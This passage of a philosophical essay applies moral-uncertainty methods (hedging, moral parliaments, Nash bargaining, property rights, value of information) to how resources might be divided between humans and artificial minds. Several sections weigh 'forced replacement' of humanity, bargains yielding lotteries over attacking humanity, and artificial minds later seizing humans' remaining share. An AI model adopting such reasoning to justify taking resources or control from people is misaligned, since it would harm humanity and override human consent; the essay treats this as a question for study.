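
This answers the worry about fanatics but not the family's whole complaint. The family will say that it either has a right to its land or doesn't, and that a probability of 0.25 is irrelevant. A defender of hedging can reply, using the two senses of "ought" again, that whether the family is wronged depends on whether it has the right, but what to do before anyone knows depends on probabilities. A careful doctor, for example, may reasonably give a patient a drug that turns out to harm him. But the doctor takes that risk for the patient's own sake, whereas someone who forces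 replacement risks violating the family's rights for the sake of others.

### Acting without knowing what is right

Sepielli's positive case for hedging begins with an asteroid that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity. People could build a device to deflect it for a million dollars. They should obviously build it, even though they almost certainly won't need it. He asks why an unlikely moral claim shouldn't sometimes guide people in the same way, when ignoring it would be terrible if it were true.

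Tarsney offers a closer parallel in which a newly elected world dictator must choose how everyone will live. The dictator is equally unsure whether pleasure or human excellence matters. In a spartan society, people would score 100 for excellence and 0 for pleasure. In machines that simulated pleasant experiences, they would score 0 for excellence and 100 for pleasure. In a free society, they would score 95 for each. The dictator knows that the free society isn't the best choice on either view, but most people would choose it and think they had good reason to. Tarsney admits that readers may favour it partly because they already like free societies. Its scores are still a reason to choose it, as they were for splitting Susan's vial.

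Critics of hedging sometimes argue that it leads to an infinite regress. Someone unsure about morality needs a rule for handling that uncertainty. But they may also be unsure whether to use My Favourite Theory, staging or expected choiceworthiness, and so need another rule to choose among them. Sepielli replies that anyone who wants guidance under factual uncertainty has the same problem, since people can doubt the rules for handling risk too. He thinks the higher-level rules will often converge on one option, or at least rule some options out. If they don't, the person may have to take a leap of faith.

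Those who reject hedging must also offer people some guidance. Tarsney argues that someone who accepts that they should simply do what is right, but doesn't know what that is, has only two options. They can act on their best guess, which amounts to following My Favourite Theory and makes their moral beliefs relevant after all, or they can choose without any reason. For the person with a credence of 0.55 in the impartial theory, acting on the best guess means taking everything from humanity for a gain of one point.

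## Dividing the future or postponing the choice

Someone torn between aggregative impartialism and loyalty to humanity could favor dividing resources between digital minds and humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom consider a split that gives digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. They estimate that a total utilitarian would find it about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be at least 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world vastly richer. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think it attractive to make such a split more likely and both extremes less likely, whether as a hedge against moral error, out of respect for moral pluralism or as practical politics.

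Unlike the utilitarian figure, which is arithmetic, the human figure is a guess that depends on how much total wealth grows. Total wealth would have to increase 10,000-fold before 0.01% of it equalled everything humanity has today. If humans kept 1%, as in the four-futures example, a hundredfold increase would be enough. Someone who cares more about humanity's leading place in the world than about its comfort might also rate the split well below 90%.

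Expected choiceworthiness favours dividing the future when humans need little, but not when each side always gains from a larger share. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good in a deworming programme as in a soup kitchen, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the theories share a unit, each percentage point of her money that she moves to deworming raises expected choiceworthiness by 0.8, so by that measure she should give it everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should instead split her money 60:40, which they justify by treating moral theories as parties to an agreement.

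### A parliament of theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version of this idea that Bostrom suggested in 2006. One imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and one acts on the result. Someone with credences of 0.60 in impartialism, 0.25 in the rights view and 0.15 in the special-obligations view would give them 60, 25 and 15 delegates in a parliament of 100.

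Delegates can offer one another votes on other motions or propose new compromises. If they reach no agreement, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose the rights delegates would then vote for the shared future and the loyalists for the human future. To the impartialists, this lottery is worth 0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 99 + 0.15 × 10 = 86.25. They would do better to support the shared future, which is worth 99 to them, and the other delegates would avoid a 60% chance that force is used.

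A real lottery could let an option that almost all delegates dislike win by luck. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should believe a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. If the 60 impartialists knew this, they could outvote everyone else and would have no reason to give up even one point. Humanity's protection thus depends on deceiving the delegates, which is harmless because they are imaginary. Newberry and Ord admit that finding the best rules for the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

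### A weighted Nash bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It requires a disagreement point, *d*, which is the result if the parties fail to agree. A party's gain from an option is the option's score minus the score of *d*. With a credence of *p* in one theory and 1 − *p* in the other, the weighted version of Nash's solution selects the option *a* that maximizes

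(*u*₁(*a*) − *u*₁(*d*))^*p* × (*u*₂(*a*) − *u*₂(*d*))^(1 − *p*).

An option is ruled out if it is worse than disagreement by any theory's standards. The theories' scores don't need a common unit, because multiplying one theory's scores by a million multiplies every option's product by a million, and the same option still comes out best. For the same reason, a theory can't gain influence just because the future is very large.

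Let *p* be the credence in impartialism. Suppose artificial minds get a share *x* of all resources, humans get the rest, and each side gets nothing if they fail to agree. If both sides value resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, the bargain maximizes *x*^*p* × (1 − *x*)^(1 − *p*). The maximum comes where *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), so artificial minds get a share *x* = *p*.

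The answer changes if the human-centred side needs only 1% of resources. The product then keeps rising until artificial minds have 99%, because humans lose nothing that this side values. Beyond 99%, humans start to lose, and the product keeps rising only if *p* is above 0.99. The table also shows an intermediate case in which the value of resources to the human-centred side grows with the square root of its share.

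| Credence in impartialism | Artificial minds' share, both sides linear | Human side values the square root of its share | Human side needs only 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

At a credence of 0.5, a human-centred view with modest needs gets 1% and a greedy one gets half. The modest view still has everything it needs, though the split looks like a reward for greed. It is harder to answer a related objection that Lloyd raises in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, where he shows that a theory can receive less merely because it is cautious about risk. In one of his cases, a cautious theory with a credence of 0.6 gets only about half the money, and he sees no reason why caution should put it at a disadvantage.

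Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different worry, which is that when both sides value resources linearly, giving artificial minds 60% of the world scores the same as a lottery with a 60% chance of giving them all of it. People who want to split their donations between charities would rarely be just as happy to let a weighted coin toss decide which charity gets everything, and they would surely prefer splitting even more strongly when humanity's survival is at stake. The bargain works best when the sides want different amounts. If humans need only 1%, for example, the worry disappears, because a certain 1% is then much better for them than a 40% chance of everything.

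### What happens without an agreement

In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point, or what happens if the talks fail, is a matter of fact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that "bargaining" between moral theories is only a metaphor, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. They discuss several candidates without settling on one.

The choice matters a great deal for the four futures. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in impartialism and 0.4 in the rights view, and scores every permissible future 1 and forced replacement 0 on the rights view. Any other two numbers in the same order would give the same results, because the bargain does not depend on the units. The options include lotteries between futures.

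| If the parties fail to agree | Result of the bargain |
|---|---|
| Each gets its worst score among all four futures | The shared future for certain |
| Each gets its worst score among undominated futures | A 60% chance of force and a 40% chance of sharing |
| Each gets its favourite with a chance equal to its credence | No answer, because the rights view has three favourites |
| Humans keep everything | No force at any credence, but no choice among the other futures |

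When the calculation includes all four futures, the impartialist's worst score is 10. Sharing then gains the impartialist 89 of a possible 90 points, and the bargain is to share at any credence in impartialism up to about 0.989. Above that, the bargain is a lottery with some chance of force, which is 55% at a credence of 0.995.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a good reason to leave out dominated options. In their example, an absurd proposal to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals shouldn't affect how a charity administrator chooses among the serious proposals. But when impartialism and the rights view are the only parties, sharing dominates both voluntary replacement and the human future. Leaving these two out raises the impartialist's worst score to 99. The impartialist's scores then range only from 99 for sharing to 100 for force, so the bargain becomes a lottery over whether to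 attack humanity.

If humans keep everything when the moral views disagree, the rights view already has its top score, so it can veto force without assigning it an infinite penalty, however small one's credence in that view is. A loyalist view could veto sharing in the same way, unless sharing made humans better off by the loyalist's own standards. Once force is ruled out, the rights view sees no other future as an improvement on disagreement, so the product of the views' gains is zero for every remaining option. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, notes this problem for any theory that gives all outcomes the same value, and calls it bad that the approach then offers almost no guidance.

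A terrible disagreement point has the opposite effect. Suppose only force and the human future are available, and a human-centred view scores them 0 and 100. If disagreement would leave humans in lasting agony, scored at −9,900, but an impartialist would rate it no worse than the human future, the bargain selects force with certainty at any credence in impartialism above 0.01. This happens because, on the human-centred view, the loss from accepting force is tiny compared with the loss from disagreement. A real negotiator might exploit such a threat, but it is no reason to think that force is right.

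### Theories as owners

Lloyd's property-rights approach gives each theory an imaginary representative who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources, in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. If the representatives make no deal, each spends their share as they see fit, and this outcome is the disagreement point. In a deal, they can offer one another money, labour, or promises about how they will use either. Kaczmarek and colleagues adopt a similar scheme, which produces the 60:40 split directly in Jane's case because neither representative would gain from a deal.

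Deals help when separate spending would be wasteful. In one case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that opposes them. Equal donations to fertility and contraception programmes would cancel out. The theories' representatives both think malaria nets do some good, so they agree to fund nets instead. Impartialists who spent their share on conquering humanity and loyalists who spent theirs on defences would have a similar reason to make peace.

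Deals can also cover later choices. Lloyd imagines two equally credible theories, each with a representative, and two batches of 100 units to spend, one now and one later. The first representative cares most about something available only now, and the second about something available only later. If each spends half of each batch, each gets 750 points. If the first controls the whole first batch and the second controls the whole second batch, each gets 1,100. A loyalist might likewise keep the Earth and leave distant planets to artificial minds.

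If the human-centred side needs only 1% of the resources, property rights and the weighted Nash bargain give different answers. With a credence of 0.4, that side's representative starts with 40%. It has no use for the other 39 percentage points, but gains nothing by giving them away. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the same situation with the example of George, who could buy his dream car or pay for malaria nets that would save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense view that permits either, but has some credence in a view that requires the donation. They hold that he may donate everything or only the share that matches his credence in the view that requires it. By this reasoning, humans could keep their full 40% or pass on everything beyond the 1% they need.

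Kaczmarek and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, and it does avoid a common complaint that moral uncertainty makes life too demanding. But giving away the surplus dominates keeping it, as the risotto dominated the foie gras in the first section. One of Nash's conditions, which they accept, rules out dominated options, and so rules out keeping the surplus.

### Whether a constraint belongs on the table

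A prohibition on killing is harder to divide than resources are. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of someone who could stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man in front of it. This person has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that favours pushing him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. Dangling only the man's legs over the track, so that he survives and one stranger dies, would violate his rights in another way rather than satisfy 90% of the prohibition.

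For indivisible choices, Lloyd gives each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the decision-maker's credence in the theory it represents. The representatives may make deals before the draw. In the trolley case they have nothing to trade, so there is a 10% chance that the decision-maker will push the man to his death. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose whichever act the lottery makes most likely. This spares the man, but in the choice between force and the human future it becomes a majority vote, as the Borda rule did.

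The lottery does better when sharing is possible, because both sides may then agree to share instead. Suppose a loyalist rates the shared future at 90% of the value of the human future, as Shulman and Bostrom estimate for their own split, and rates forced replacement at zero. The loyalist prefers certain sharing to the lottery if the credence in impartialism is above 0.1, and an impartialist prefers it if that credence is below about 0.989, so both would agree to share at any credence between the two.

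The outcome of the bargain also depends on which choices are negotiated together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She thinks two moral theories are equally likely to be right: a utilitarian theory on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense theory on which the killing matters much more. If she considers both choices together, the bargaining outcome is to let the two die and give to extinction work, but if she considers them separately, it is to toss a coin for each. Similarly, if someone first decides whether to use force and only later how to divide resources, humans have no share to offer in return for their lives.

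Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should bargain over every plan they can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should. The rule is sensible, but it may be unclear how much of humanity's future anyone can decide on at once. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged their approach inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the published version, which finds the approach neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

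A believer in rights can object to the whole procedure because the property-rights approach divides the decision-maker's resources, and other people's lives and homes are not among them. On this view, constraints limit what anyone may bargain over, so forced replacement must be ruled out before bargaining begins. That would fit the approach's own idea of ownership. But if every theory with some credence could rule out options, the same opposing absolute duties that made infinite penalties unworkable could leave nothing to bargain over. Using constraints as limits still requires a way to decide which constraints are credible enough.

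### Whether a division would last

Moral views can change after a bargain. Lloyd doesn't want people to be governed by the "dead hand" of their old beliefs, so in his model they should act as if they had always had their present credences. If both sides value resources linearly and someone's credence in impartialism rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the human share should fall from 40% to 5%, even if the human-centred representative had made concessions to secure it. That seems fair between imaginary representatives, but actual humans and artificial minds would find it hard to plan their lives around shares that could change in this way. Once they own their shares, taking anything back could violate their rights. The person's new beliefs could then guide only the use of resources they hadn't yet given away.

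Dividing the future would also leave the motive for force in place. Taking the last 1% from humans is worth one point to an impartialist at the start and nearly as much a year later, when the artificial minds would control 99% of the resources and humans would find it much harder to resist. The four-futures example assumes that the shared future lasts, but a stable division would need either reliable enforcement or artificial minds that respected constraints without it. Humans might do better to keep a larger share than they need if the extra made them safer.

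### The value of waiting

Unlike most choices, replacing humanity may be impossible to undo. If humans keep the world for another century, they can still share it or give it up afterwards. Sharing is also hard to reverse, since humans would have to dispossess the artificial minds to recover everything. Waiting therefore keeps options open, which is valuable if moral understanding can improve.

MacAskill and colleagues measure the value of moral information by how much it would raise the expected choiceworthiness of one's decision. In their example, the head of a foundation can spend $10 million on malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or on campaigns to free hens from cages. She has 99% credence that better conditions for hens have no value, and 1% credence that the campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy years. The campaigns' expected value is 38,000 healthy years,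 so she should buy nets.

If she could learn the truth for certain, she would have a 1% chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the price of the nets. If studying the question gave the right answer only 90% of the time, it would be worth about $2.3 million. At 75% accuracy it would be worth about $300,000, and at 70% nothing, because no result would change her decision.

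We can do the same calculation for the four futures. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in impartialism and 0.1 in a rights view on which forced replacement scores −1,000 and every other future scores 0.

| Options available | Best choice now | Value of perfect information | Value of information that is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force or the human future | Human future | 81 points | About 63 points |
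| All four futures | Shared future | 0.9 points | Nothing |

Without a compromise, moral inquiry is extremely valuable, because choosing wrongly between force and the human future would be so bad. When sharing is possible, inquiry can add at most one point. It would have to be more than about 99.1% reliable to justify switching from sharing to force, a standard that moral philosophy has rarely met. A good compromise therefore removes most of the reason to wait. Someone with credence in the special-obligations view has more reason to wait, since they might conclude on further reflection that the human future is better than sharing.

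For an impartialist, waiting also loses value, because humans keep using resources that artificial minds could use better. Suppose someone could either share the future now or wait until they know for certain which theory is correct. If impartialism turns out to be correct, waiting gains one point from using force but loses 90 points multiplied by the fraction of the future spent waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if that fraction is below 1/90. The limit is about 111 years for a future of 10,000 years, and about 11 million years for a future of a billion years.

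The limit is much shorter if waiting is dangerous. If humanity alone had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself and every prospect of artificial minds, and sharing would end that danger, an impartialist would accept a wait of only about ten years for the extra point. The example sets aside the possibility that artificial minds would lack consciousness, which would make the case for waiting much stronger. Waiting also requires enforcement, since a delay that only cautious people observe would leave the choice to everyone else.

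MacAskill and colleagues have some grounds for expecting moral views to improve: common moral beliefs once supported slavery and the subjection of women, and they estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its income on working out what people ought to do. But time alone doesn't produce moral knowledge, and if humans did all the reflecting, they would be judging a question in which they have a stake.

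Sharing in stages would reduce the value lost while humans reflect. In a future of 10,000 years, humans could give artificial minds half of all resources now and wait a century before deciding whether to give them the other 49% they would receive in the shared future. This delay would lose less than half a point on the impartialist scale. Meanwhile, humans would learn how the artificial minds treated them while they still had resources to lose.
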